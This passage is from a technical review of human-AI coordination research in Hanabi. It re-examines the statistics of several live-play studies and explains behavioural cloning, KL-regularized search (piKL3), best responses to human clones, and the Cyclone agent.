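Some of these plays may not lower the score. For example, if the deck is empty, the team has two lives left and Ben has nothing useful to play on his last turn, he can play a dead card and the score stays the same. An agent trained only to maximize score has no reason to avoid that move, and one such ending every three games would be enough to produce a rate of about 1%. A human partner might still find it baffling. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about the rates for this measure and the slope for playing known playable cards, so neither result is strong evidence.

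The button for questionable moves suits the problem better than rates from games without people because it records the moves that bothered someone. Researchers could check each of these moves against what the agent knew at the time.

### Hundreds of ratings, seven agents

A more basic problem with the correlations is that a measure taken from games between programs has only one value per agent. Everyone who played with SmartBot, for example, has the same value. Leaving out RandomBot, around 420 of the 482 sets of ratings remain, but there are only seven different values to compare them with. Same-method cross-play has five, because the hand-written bots don't have a score. A correlation of 0.2 would be overwhelming evidence of a real relation if it came from 420 independent observations, but these are not independent.

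Having a hundred more people play with SmartBot would make its average rating more precise, but it wouldn't help show whether agents that resemble SmartBot in some respect get good ratings, which would require testing more agents.

The effect is easy to work out for an ordinary linear correlation. Let r be the correlation between a measure and individual ratings, and let ρ be the correlation between the same measure and the agents' average ratings, with each agent weighted by its number of ratings. Then

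r = ρ × η

where η² is the share of all variation in ratings that comes from differences between the agents' averages. The rest is disagreement among people who met the same agent, and no measure of the agent alone can account for it.

If differences between agents make up 15% of the variation, η is about 0.39, and the −0.200 for bad discards corresponds to a ρ of about −0.52. This is a much stronger relation, but it would not be statistically significant if each agent counts once. To reach p < 0.05, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.75 in either direction with seven agents, or 0.88 with five.

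The discard result would meet that threshold only if agents accounted for less than about 7% of the variation, and the same limit applies to same-method cross-play. I doubt the share is that small. In the student experiment by Attig and colleagues, partner type accounted for about 40% of the variation in perceived cooperativity, although their three partners, one of them human, probably differed from each other more than these seven do.

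The formula also makes the comparison with score unfair, even when the two correlations are similar in size. Score varies from person to person, so it can correlate with differences in how people rate the same agent, which a fixed property of the agent cannot do.

The sample is effectively smaller than seven, since three of the agents are levels of one method, off-belief learning. All three vary their actions more than any of the other four. Measured by entropy, or how evenly an agent spreads its choices, level 2 acts as if it used about 17 of the 20 possible actions equally often, compared with 15 for SmartBot and 13 for HolmesBot. The off-belief agents also have the lowest "instantaneous coordination", which measures how closely one player's move is tied to the partner's next one. If people liked these agents for any reason, both measures would appear to predict good ratings. A designer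 who then rewarded variety might get an agent that varies its moves but is no easier to understand.

The discard measure has the same problem. Across the seven agents, it has a 0.94 correlation with being a hand-written bot, so the −0.200 result might reflect the discards or anything else that distinguishes SmartBot and HolmesBot from the learned agents.

Some agents were also added to the experiment late, so people who signed up early could not have been paired with them. If the later participants were more experienced or more forgiving, the late agents' ratings would differ for that reason alone. Comparing two agents only among people who could have been assigned to either one would avoid this problem but reduce the sample size.

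This doesn't weaken the direct comparisons between agents, such as the finding that people scored higher with the off-belief agents than with other-play, because the study had many people per agent. But finding general predictors requires many agents, and seven are too few to choose between the candidate explanations.

### SmartBot and other-play again

The 2021 and 2025 studies both used the agents SmartBot and other-play. Siu and colleagues describe the two agents as comparable in the 2025 study and say that this supports their 2021 study.

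| | 2021 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 241 |
| Partners per person | SmartBot and other-play | Two of eight, at random |
| People who met both agents | 29 | About 9, if all pairs were equally likely |
| Games analysed per partner | 3 | 3 |
| Finding on the two agents | Clear preference for SmartBot, no detected difference in score | Comparable |

The later result fits the 2021 finding on scores but does not support the finding on preference. If people really did rate the two agents about equally, the result is evidence against that preference. Siu and colleagues made the preference the main conclusion of their 2021 paper, so the difference needs an explanation.

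The larger study's design may explain part of this. Eight agents form 28 possible pairs, so only about nine of the 241 people would have played with both SmartBot and other-play. That gives the larger study fewer direct comparisons on this question than the smaller one. It mostly compares one group's ratings of SmartBot with another group's ratings of other-play, and people differ in how generously they rate, which could hide a moderate preference.

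How people judge other-play also depends on the other partner they played with. In 2021, everyone who judged other-play compared it with SmartBot. In 2025, about one in seven of the people who played with other-play would have had RandomBot as their other partner, and almost any agent seems competent compared with RandomBot.

Players' experience could explain the rest. In the 2021 study, self-described experts made up about two-thirds of the group, and they were the main ones who disliked other-play. A group with a smaller share of experts should then produce roughly the 2025 results, even if the agents were the same and players at each level of experience reacted to them as before. The 2025 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi before playing, so comparing the two agents separately among experienced and inexperienced players would test this directly.

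## How agents are regularized toward human play

None of the learned agents in these live studies had trained on recorded human games, which are a direct source of human conventions. A simple way to use such records is to train a network to imitate people, then train an agent to play well with that network. In 2022, Hu and colleagues described weaknesses in both steps and proposed piKL3, which penalizes an agent for moves people would rarely make.

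### Cloning recorded moves

In behavioural cloning, a network receives everything one player had seen before a turn, written τⁱ, and gives each possible action a probability, π_BC(a | τⁱ). Training minimizes

−Σ log π_BC(a | τⁱ)

where the sum runs over the moves people actually made. The penalty is large when the network gave the real move a low probability. Whether the move was any good makes no difference.

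Hu and colleagues cloned players from about 240,000 two-player games on Board Game Arena. They took every game from a certain period, including the bad ones, and set aside 5,000 for validation and testing. The training games averaged 15.88 points. The clone predicted 63.63% of the moves in the test games and averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself.

The clone outscored the people it imitates because it always made the move it predicted was most likely. Most people avoid any particular blunder, so this filters out rare mistakes. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) also had a clone with the same accuracy choose moves at random, in proportion to its predicted probabilities. Its average score fell from 19.72 to 8.81, because random choice brings the rare mistakes back and makes bombing out more likely.

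### Why the clone is a weak model of good players

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes clones, models trained to imitate people, that play chess, Go and Diplomacy worse than the people they learned from. A clone predicts a move from patterns in past games without calculating what will follow, whereas strong players plan ahead.

A clone can score lower than the human games it was trained on. The two-player hanab.live games that Dizdarević and colleagues used to build their clones averaged 23.09 points, but two of the clones averaged only about 19.6 and 19.0 when paired with copies of themselves. The Board Game Arena clone, however, scores higher than the average of its training games.

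Most of that deficit comes from games in which the clones scored zero. This happened in 11.4% and 17.7% of the two clones' games, and without those games they would average about 22.1 and 23.0. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the clones, because the lowest score in the human data is 1, which suggests that the collection left out games lost on lives. The clones seem to play ordinary positions almost as well as people do but lose all their lives more often.

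An agent that trains with such a partner learns to work around mistakes that good players wouldn't make. For example, it might use a second hint token to confirm a hint that an experienced player would have understood the first time.

### Why a best response can exploit the clone

The second step of the recipe puts the clone in one seat and trains an agent for the other:

max over π of J(π, π_BC)

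The resulting agent is a *best response* to the clone, and Hu and colleagues call it BR-BC. The clone never changes, so the agent can treat it as part of the game and learn by ordinary trial and error. If the clone were a perfect model of human play, the agent would be the best possible partner for people.

Carroll et al. (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the idea in a game based on Overcooked. Agents designed to play with a learned human model did much better with that model than self-play agents did. They also did better with real people, but by a smaller margin.

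One problem is that a clone must produce a move even in positions that people never reach. Suppose Ana is the agent and Ben is the clone. Ana repeats a hint Ben has already received, which people hardly ever do, and Ben happens to respond by playing his newest card. If he does this reliably, Ana can learn to repeat a hint whenever his newest card is playable, which would earn points in training but confuse a human partner.

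Agents trained as best responses to human clones end up far from human play. When Dizdarević and colleagues limited the human data to 1,000 two-player games, their clones predicted 46% of the moves in unseen games, compared with 25% for best responses to clones. Exploitation of the clones may not explain the whole difference, because many positions have more than one good move and the two kinds of agent used different network designs.

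A clone can also fail to do things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human play in Overcooked with games played by learned human models and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour. An agent trained as a best response to those models gets no practice with the missing behaviour.

Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, modelled human play in Hanabi with 12 weighted factors, such as the value of playing a playable card or of singling one out with a hint. He chose the weights to match as many as possible of 376 of his own decisions, and they matched 64.2%. He then searched for the agent weights that scored best when paired with this imitation. Since only 12 numbers define how the agent plays, it can't develop an elaborate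 code. However, the imitation models only one person, and he measured its accuracy on the same decisions he used to choose its weights.

### A price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues developed a more general way to keep a strong agent close to people, called *piKL*. It starts from an *anchor policy*, usually a human clone, and an estimate Q(a) of the final score after each action a. The agent's policy π maximizes

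Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π_anchor(a)]

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent favours moves to which the anchor assigns low probability. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This requires Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/π_anchor(a)] to have the same value for every action, which gives the rule

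P(a) ∝ π_anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

With a very large λ, the agent copies the anchor policy. As λ approaches zero, it takes the action with the highest estimated score, however unusual. An agent doesn't need to be unpredictable in a cooperative game, so it can also take the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log π_anchor(a) instead of sampling one.

Suppose Ana has only two sensible moves. People would hint "green" 90% of the time and "4" the other 10%. Her estimates are 18 points after "green" and 19 after "4". These numbers are invented. The rule gives:

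| λ | Probability of "green" | Probability of "4" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| 0.25 | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.9% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9% |

The preferred move flips at λ = 1/log 9, or about 0.46. Below that, the extra point matters more than the human preference.

The outcome changes if "green" is a blunder that would probably lose the last life. Suppose the estimates are now 10 points for "green" and 18 for "4". At λ = 2, a nine-to-one human preference for "green" is worth 2 × log 9, or about 4.4 points, which is less than the 8-point gap, so Ana now hints "4". The same penalty can therefore preserve conventions and still remove bad mistakes, because avoiding a disaster usually gains many more points than giving up a convention.

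### Searching with a human anchor

In Hanabi, the estimates Q(a) come from *search*. The software samples possible hands for the player about to move, tries each legal action, and simulates the rest of the game with a fixed policy for both players. Q(a) is the average final score of the simulated games that follow action a. Jacob and colleagues used the clone as both the anchor and the simulation policy, and ran 10,000 simulated games per decision.

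A belief model supplies the possible hands, as in off-belief learning, but here it learns from games between clones. If the hands were calculated exactly instead, a human move that the clone would never make would rule out every possible hand and stop the search.

Jacob and colleagues measured how often the search matched recorded human moves and how well two searching players scored together when both always took their top-rated action. The last row shows the clone without search.

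| λ | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 19.72 |

At λ = 2, search adds 3.2 points and lowers accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. According to the researchers, the search avoided many of the clone's mistakes, especially those that lost the game outright, while keeping human signalling conventions.

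Removing the penalty altogether lowers the score as well as the accuracy. Each player's simulations assume the partner plays like an ordinary clone, but the partner is searching too. The penalty keeps both players close enough to the clone for that assumption to be roughly right, and without it they drift away from the clone and misread each other.

The search may also model strong players better than weak ones. In games that scored at least 20 points, the accuracy lost at λ = 2 was about half as large. Jacob and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive at best, since selecting games by final score introduces other differences.

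### Imitations at several levels of skill

The full piKL3 method begins by replacing the clone with a stronger and more varied model of people. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 new games in which both players searched with the clone as their anchor. Each player drew a separate λ for the game, from bell curves centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. Players with a higher λ stayed closer to the clone but played less well.

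The researchers then trained a new network to imitate these games, with the centre of the λ curve as an extra input. They call it piKL-IL, for imitation learning. Changing that input changes the network's style of play without another search. The procedure can be repeated with the new network running the simulations, but the original clone always remains the anchor so that errors don't move the agent away from human play. In Hanabi one round was enough, though it took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

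The table gives the new model's average score with a copy of itself and with piKL-BR, the agent that Hu and colleagues trained next.

| λ input | With a copy | With piKL-BR |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| 2 | 22.36 | 23.20 |
| 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

Every setting scores higher than the clone's 19.72, so the model provides stronger training partners. But they cover less of the skill range than Hu and colleagues intended, which was from average players to exceptional ones. The four scores span less than a point, and the lowest is almost six points above the average of the recorded games. Many of those games paired people with different habits, which lowers their scores, but an agent that trains with these partners still gets little practice with beginners.

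### A best response with a penalty

To train piKL-BR, Hu and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the points it earns and the estimated value of the next decision. Normally the next decision is the action with the highest estimate. Their version chooses it by

a′ = argmax over a of [ Q(τ′, a) + λ log π_BC(a | τ′) ]

and then updates the value of the earlier action a in position τ:

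Q(τ, a) ← r + γ Q(τ′, a′)

Here τ′ is what the player has seen by its next turn, r is the reward in between, and γ is a discount on later points. The penalty affects which action the agent chooses but isn't subtracted from that action's value, so Q remains an estimate of points. The agent applies the same penalty when it chooses actions during play.

The partner was piKL-IL, with a new λ input in each game. For the agent's own penalty, Hu and colleagues chose λ = 0.1, which is very mild. With this setting, an action that is a thousand times less likely than another under the clone's policy needs an advantage of only about 0.7 points. The penalty mostly affects close decisions, where it favours the more human move. It discourages tricks that gain a small fraction of a point with one particular network, but the agent would usually still use a trick that gains two points.

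For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary best response to the original clone, with no penalty. It averaged 23.19 points with that clone, about as much as piKL-BR scored with its stronger partners. They took this as a sign that the ordinary agent had overfitted to the clone's flaws.

The score alone is weak evidence of that. In the earlier search experiments, Jacob and colleagues paired one searching player with a partner that followed the clone. These pairs averaged 22.41 at λ = 2 and 23.07 at λ = 0.5, so a player can score almost as well with this partner while choosing mostly human moves. A better test would examine the ordinary agent's moves and check whether its gains disappear when it is paired with a different imitation of the same players.

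### Search to prevent severe mistakes

piKL3 also searches during the game to guard against terrible moves in positions that never came up in training. The anchor in this search is piKL-BR, which also makes the agent's moves in the simulations. An imitation network without the λ input makes the person's moves, so the software doesn't need an estimate of the person's skill. Hu and colleagues halved the number of simulated games to 5,000 per decision to make live play fast enough.

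Search uses a λ of 2, 20 times the value used to train piKL-BR. If the network gives one move nine times the probability of another, search overrides that preference only when the less likely move has an expected gain of more than 4.4 points. Small differences in the estimates therefore don't change the agent's usual style, but a few simulated turns are enough to identify a move that is about to lose the game.

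This protection is limited because the belief model learned from games between piKL-BR and an imitation, so its guesses about hidden cards can also be wrong when a person plays very differently. Search is therefore better suited to preventing an obvious disaster than to working out what an unusual hint meant. The method also doesn't adjust its penalty to an individual over repeated games, though the researchers suggest this as future work. They had too few live games to test the three parts of piKL3 separately, so their results with people don't show which part helped.

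### How much regularization is enough?

Starting from a human clone doesn't keep an agent human-like if later training has no penalty for diverging from the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues continued training one clone in self-play with eight different penalty weights, λ. The training loss was (1 − λ) times the usual self-play loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the clone, with λ between 0 and 1. These values aren't comparable with those in piKL3, where λ sets a penalty in points.

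The original clone predicted 67.4% of human moves in the test games. After self-play without a penalty, accuracy fell to 32.7%. The agent scored higher than the clone when each played with a copy of itself, but it coordinated poorly with the clone it had started from. A penalty weight of 0.01 didn't prevent this either. Accuracy was 57.1% at a weight of 0.08 and 65.6% at 0.30.

A penalty that is too strong preserves the clone's mistakes. At a weight of 0.70, the agent scored zero in 113 of 5,000 self-play games, compared with none at 0.20. The best average self-play score, 23.42, came at a weight of 0.13, where the agent predicted human play with 60.5% accuracy. The weight with the best self-play score is therefore not the one that best predicts human play, and neither measure alone is enough to choose the best weight for a human partner.

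### Human data with colour symmetry built in

piKL3 is based on human data, but it also uses symmetry, as other-play does. Each time Hu and colleagues used a player's record for training, they drew a new permutation of the colours and applied it to both what the player saw and the move the player made.

After the colours are shuffled, a game record and its recoloured version are equally common. The best predictor of this data must therefore respect the colour symmetry, though a real network does so only approximately. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) instead builds the symmetry into the network's structure, which guarantees it, and reports that this improves coordination in Hanabi.

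The symmetry also carries over to a best response. Recolouring both players with the same permutation φ leaves their score unchanged, and recolouring a symmetric clone leaves the clone unchanged, so

J(π, π_BC) = J(φ(π), φ(π_BC)) = J(φ(π), π_BC)

A convention that gives green a special role can't score higher with this clone than the same convention with blue in that role. The penalty doesn't favour either colour, since the clone assigns both versions the same probability. Training with the clone therefore gives an agent no incentive to treat colours differently, except where actions tie or the networks are inaccurate.

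Other-play, off-belief learning and piKL3 all discourage codes tied to particular colours. In other-play, the remaining conventions depend partly on the training run; in off-belief learning, they develop from the literal content of hints; and in piKL3, they come from recorded games. If people score higher with piKL3 than with other-play, that isn't evidence against colour symmetry, because both agents have it.

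Separating the effects of human data and colour shuffling would require an agent trained on human games without shuffling. Clone Bot offers a partial comparison, since shuffling raised its average self-play score by about a point. Shuffling can therefore help even with a large set of human games, partly because each game can be recoloured in 120 ways. However, an agent trained on shuffled games could not learn any habits that people attach to a particular colour.

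## How human-data agents performed with novices and experts

Hu and colleagues ran two experiments in which people played with piKL3 and BR-BC, the ordinary best response to a human clone. In the first, strangers of every skill level played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. In the second, experts played repeatedly with both agents. Kantack had already entered a much simpler agent, trained with a clone of one person, in a competition with human partners.

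### Fifty-six testers and three hidden partners

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook, Board Game Arena's forum and two Discord channels where enthusiasts discuss conventions. Each tester played with piKL3, BR-BC and a human expert in random order. The experts came from a well-known Discord group, and all had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

To hide which partner was which, the researchers gave every player a random username, disabled chat and replays, and set up all the games automatically. Both agents also paused before moving, since an instant reply would have given them away, and paused longer when they rated several moves about equally.

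Testers received a gift card for completing their games, and the expert partners earned money for their time. Scoring was strict. The table gives average scores with standard errors, grouped by testers' self-described skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
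| Intermediates (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

Beginners averaged over five points more with either piKL3 or BR-BC than with a human expert, and intermediates averaged four to five points more. But expert testers scored 3.9 points less with piKL3 than with a fellow expert, and 6.2 points less with BR-BC.

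### Lost games account for most of the gap

Hu and colleagues do not report how many games ended in bombing out, but their standard errors narrow it down. Most finished games score around 20 or more, so every zero adds a lot of spread. If k of n games score zero and the average over all n games is m, then

n × SE² ≥ m² × k/(n − k)

The two sides are equal when all the other games have the same score. For expert testers with expert partners, the left side is about 5. A single score of zero would make the right side about 41, so none of those 14 teams bombed out.

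In most other cells the formula gives only an upper limit on the number of zeros. The true counts are probably at or close to that limit, because fewer zeros would require some extremely low nonzero scores. The newcomers' result with piKL3 can only come from one score of 0 and one of 20.

| Testers | Zeros with a human expert | Zeros with BR-BC | Zeros with piKL3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newcomers (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
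| Beginners (17) | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Intermediates (23) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Experts (14) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All (56) | 20 | 13 | 13 |

If these counts are right, games that did not end in zero averaged 22.6 points with human experts, 21.8 with BR-BC and 22.4 with piKL3. Even beginners paired with a human expert averaged about 22 in the seven games they did not lose. The agents' overall advantage therefore came from losing fewer games, and experts did better with one another mostly because they lost none.

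### A system that only some players know

Hu and colleagues attribute the experts' success with one another to shared conventions. Expert communities have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, and players who follow the communities' discussions can quickly recognise which set a partner is using. Two experts who meet anonymously may therefore already know each other's conventions.

H-Group, an online community of Hanabi players, publishes a long list of conventions that its members agree on at the start of a game. In *The Beginner's Guide*, H-Group asks new players for an hour of preparation and compares playing without knowing what the basic hints mean to people flailing their arms to find each other in a dark room.

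Recorded games suggest that such a system works between people who have hardly played together. Fukushima and Puphal looked at pairs on hanab.live who had one recorded game together and at most two recorded games each. Their plays failed 22.1 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. For pairs with five or more games together, the figure was 26.6 points, so most of the benefit was there from the first game. The records are incomplete, so some of these pairs may have played together before.

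Beginners can easily misread experts, and it is just as dangerous when experts misread beginners. Suppose Ben is an expert whose newest card has had no hints, and Ana hints "green" about one of his other cards. Under a convention called the *finesse*, this can tell Ben to play the newest card. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which someone played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about a different card. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. But if Ana is a beginner who just wanted to tell Ben about a green card, he may play the newest card and lose a life.

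Hu and colleagues published scores but no analysis of the moves, so it is unknown whether this happened in the experiment. Beginners also lost five or six of their 17 games with each agent, so some of the agents' losses with experts probably had nothing to do with advanced conventions.

The agents had learned from a more mixed population. Their human data came from Board Game Arena, whose help page warns that many players there use different conventions. Hu and colleagues think the site has relatively few experts, who tend to play elsewhere. This would help the agents play with beginners and intermediates but leave them less familiar with expert habits.

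BR-BC may have learned to give redundant hints to its error-prone clone, which would save lives with a beginner but waste hint tokens with an expert. That fits its results, which were slightly better than piKL3's with beginners and intermediates and worse with experts, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

### Does piKL3 outperform human experts?

Hu and colleagues write that piKL3 outperforms human experts when both play with a diverse group of people. Its overall lead is 17.18 − 14.54 = 2.64 points. If the two averages came from separate groups of testers, the standard error of the difference would be

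√(1.47² + 1.28²) ≈ 1.95

piKL3's lead over the experts is about 1.35 standard errors (two-sided p ≈ 0.18). The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.2 points in the experts' favour to 6.5 in piKL3's. BR-BC leads the experts by 2.19 points (p ≈ 0.26) and trails piKL3 by 0.45, a difference the researchers describe as not significant.

This calculation ignores the fact that the same 56 people played with every partner. A paired analysis, which compares each tester's score with one partner against the same tester's score with another, could be tighter, but Hu and colleagues do not report one. If r is the correlation between testers' scores with the human expert and with piKL3, the standard error becomes

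√(1.47² + 1.28² − 2r × 1.47 × 1.28)

For the lead to reach p < 0.05, r would have to be about 0.55 or higher. Differences between the four skill groups account for only about 0.12 of that. The rest would have to come from testers within each group scoring very consistently from one partner to the next, which is a lot to expect when each result is a single game that may end in zero.

The evidence that the best partner depends on skill is stronger. The 42 testers below expert level averaged 16.5 points with piKL3 and 11.7 with a human expert, a difference of 4.8 (standard error about 2.3). The 14 expert testers averaged 3.9 points less with piKL3 than with a human expert (standard error about 2.2). The gap between these two results is 8.7 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The choice to merge the three lower groups was made after seeing the results, so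 even this p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

The overall ranking therefore depends on the share of experts among the testers. A quarter of the testers called themselves experts. If the averages within each group stayed the same, human experts would overtake piKL3 in any pool with more than about 55% experts.

Hu and colleagues do not report how many experts took part. If a few experts covered all 56 games, the result depends heavily on how those few adapt to weaker players. The researchers add that standard two-player Hanabi is not especially popular among advanced players, who mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together afterwards. An expert's low score with strangers may be weak evidence of how well that expert could teach or accommodate a beginner over several games.

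### Repeated games with both agents

Hu and colleagues suspected that piKL3's advantage over BR-BC would be clearer with experts, because piKL3 had trained with stronger imitations of people and searches for severe mistakes during the game. They recruited experts to play up to 20 games each. Every expert started with a randomly chosen agent and switched agents after each game. The experts earned $0.60 per point, but nothing for a game in which they lost all three lives.

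| Result with experts | BR-BC | piKL3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 25 (22.5%) | 36 (31.9%) |

Players lost at most eight games with BR-BC and at most six with piKL3, according to the formula for zeros. If those limits are close to the true counts, fewer losses account for a little under half of piKL3's 1.02-point lead, and higher scores in the other games account for the rest.

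The paper reports p = 0.097 for the scores and p = 0.058 for the perfect games, and describes both results as "strongly suggestive". It does not name the tests, but simple one-sided tests that treat every game as independent reproduce both numbers. For the scores, the standard error of the difference is √(0.59² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.79, so the difference is 1.30 standard errors. The p-value is 0.097 if the test counts only differences at least this large in piKL3's favour, and about 0.19 if it is two-sided and counts them in either direction.

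The two agents together had perfect games 27.2% of the time. Based on this pooled rate, the standard error of the difference between them is 5.9 percentage points. The observed difference of 9.3 points is 1.57 standard errors (one-sided p = 0.058, two-sided p ≈ 0.12).

A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction and built the experiment to check it, but neither result reaches the usual threshold for significance. The two measures also come from the same games, so they are not independent evidence. The 95% interval for the score difference, from about −0.5 to 2.6 points, includes both no benefit and a benefit that experts would certainly notice.

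The assumption that games are independent is also doubtful. Each expert could play at most 20 games, so at least 12 took part, and each probably played many games. Alternating the agents evens out differences in skill, but a player's habits may suit piKL3 better than BR-BC, or the reverse. The same match or mismatch would then recur across that player's games with an agent, and the real uncertainty would be larger than these tests assume.

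Unlike the testers, these experts knew which agent they were playing with. An expert who expected one agent to be better might have tried harder with it, or assumed there was a good reason for its odd moves. Paying the experts by points gave them a reason to do well with both agents, but it could not remove their expectations.

They also had time to learn each agent's habits, so each agent was an unfamiliar partner only in their first game with it. The expert testers in the first experiment had averaged 19.29 points with piKL3 and 16.93 with BR-BC, about three and four points below the averages here. Learning could explain the increase, but so could a different group of players, and with only 14 testers, much of it could be chance. Scores by game number would help separate these explanations, but Hu and colleagues report only the averages.

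Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence that both agents are workable partners than that piKL3 is better than BR-BC. BR-BC averaged over 21 points with experts once they were familiar with it, and did about as well as piKL3 with players below expert level. It may still have exploited its clone's flaws and confused human partners to some extent, which was the concern about using an ordinary best response.

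### The comparisons left out

Any lead piKL3 had over BR-BC is hard to explain without separate tests of piKL3's three parts: search during the game, stronger training partners and a penalty on unusual moves. Testing BR-BC with search added would have been especially useful. If that version had matched piKL3, the other two parts would have been unnecessary for these players.

Hu and colleagues also left out other-play and off-belief learning. They considered the comparison unfair because agents trained without human data score much lower with a human clone. But BR-BC trained with its human clone, and piKL3 trained with agents derived from that clone, so their scores with a clone partly measure familiarity. Live players would have been a harder and more informative test for all of these agents.

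The later study by Siu and colleagues has the opposite gap, so neither study can show whether people do better with an agent that learned from records of human play or with one that developed its conventions from the literal meaning of hints.

The piKL3 experiments also did not include preference ratings like those in the two studies by Siu and colleagues. In the first experiment, testers met a human expert and two agents under random names, so they could have rated all three without knowing which was which. Attig and colleagues later collected ratings of a person and two agents in a similar way.

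An expert who has played ten games with an agent can also judge well whether its hints make sense. Beginners may have scored higher with piKL3 because its hints were easy to understand or because it quietly compensated for their mistakes, and the scores alone don't show which. A beginner might like an agent that gives clear hints much more than one that compensates for mistakes.

### A clone of one player

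An earlier competition included an agent trained with an imitation of a human player and another described as off-belief. In 2021, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory challenged its staff to build Hanabi agents that play well with people they had not played with before. The winner was Cyclone, for which Kantack had modelled his own play using 12 weighted factors.

The competition had seven agents: four from the laboratory and three from outside, which were Rainbow, a hand-written bot called Fireflower, and a version of SAD labelled "off-belief". Twenty-one people played two standard two-player games with each agent. The agents had neutral names such as "Agent A" and kept no memory between games, but people could use what they learned in the first game in the second.

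Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about four more than the "off-belief" agent. Kantack calls this a record for play with people, ahead of the 15.75 that Hu and colleagues reported for other-play, but the players were different and the scoring may have been too. Bard and colleagues, who released the software the competition ran on, score lost games as zero, but Kantack does not say whether the competition did.

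The number of games is also uncertain. Twenty-one people playing two games each would produce 42 games per agent, but the paper's results mention at least 49, and a news article by Johns Hopkins APL (2022) mentions 40. Kantack does not describe the players' experience, so readers cannot check whether Cyclone, like piKL3, did relatively better with novices.

The four-point lead is weak evidence against off-belief learning in general. Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, describe the losing agent as a special off-belief version of SAD made for the competition. They do not give its level or training method, both of which strongly affect how such an agent plays.

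### What "human-complementary" meant

Kantack produced three sets of weights for the same agent. The *human-like* version matched his own recorded decisions as closely as possible, the *self-play* version scored well with a copy of itself, and the *human-complementary* version scored well with the human-like one. The human-complementary version entered the competition. The idea is that a person's best partner may play differently from them, in ways that make up for their weaknesses.

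The table shows some of the weights. In all three versions, a failed play has a weight of −1 when the team can lose a life without ending the game.

| Factor | Human-like | Human-complementary | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Partner plays a playable card | 1.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Discarding a card that is not the last needed copy | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Discarding a card the team can no longer use | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
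| Playing a card that a hint singled out | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Singling out a playable card | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Singling out an unplayable card | 0 | −5 | −4 |

The complementary version discards more readily than the human-like one and gives much more weight to whether its partner can play. Kantack suggests that it takes over the discarding because it is better than a person at identifying which cards are safe to discard, which frees the partner to do other things.

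It also applies different standards to giving and receiving hints. It avoids singling out an unplayable card, since a person would probably play it. But when it receives a hint, it relies less than the self-play version on the rule that a singled-out card is playable, because the imitation of Kantack often broke that rule. Two copies of one agent would have no reason to develop this combination, which makes sense only with a partner who expects others to follow the rule more strictly than they do themselves.

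Cyclone also discards some cards that a person might keep. Once the deck is down to 29 cards, it freely discards the 5 of any colour whose stack is still empty. This rules out a perfect score but can raise the average score, because the team probably won't finish that colour anyway. Experts who care most about perfect games might well dislike this.

The published weights describe this style only loosely. The human-complementary version assigns infinite value to playing a playable card. Taken literally, this would make it play any card with a slight chance of being playable.

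There is little evidence that complementary play, rather than the agent's simple design, helped with real people. During development, Kantack's team tried the human-complementary and self-play versions with human partners. They had expected a difference but report identical average scores. Only two people took part, both very experienced, and the researchers warn against generalizing from them. Entering both versions in the competition could have settled the question, but Kantack entered only one.

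Those same development games are the paper's main evidence that Cyclone might be a better partner than a person. Human pairs averaged 17 points, while a person paired with the human-complementary agent averaged over 20. The agent scored 16.5 with the 21 competition players, but the paper reports no human-only teams from the competition for comparison.

Johns Hopkins APL later added moves from 10,000 players in online game records. It reports that this significantly improved Cyclone's play with people, but gives no scores.

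## What recorded human games and imitation players add

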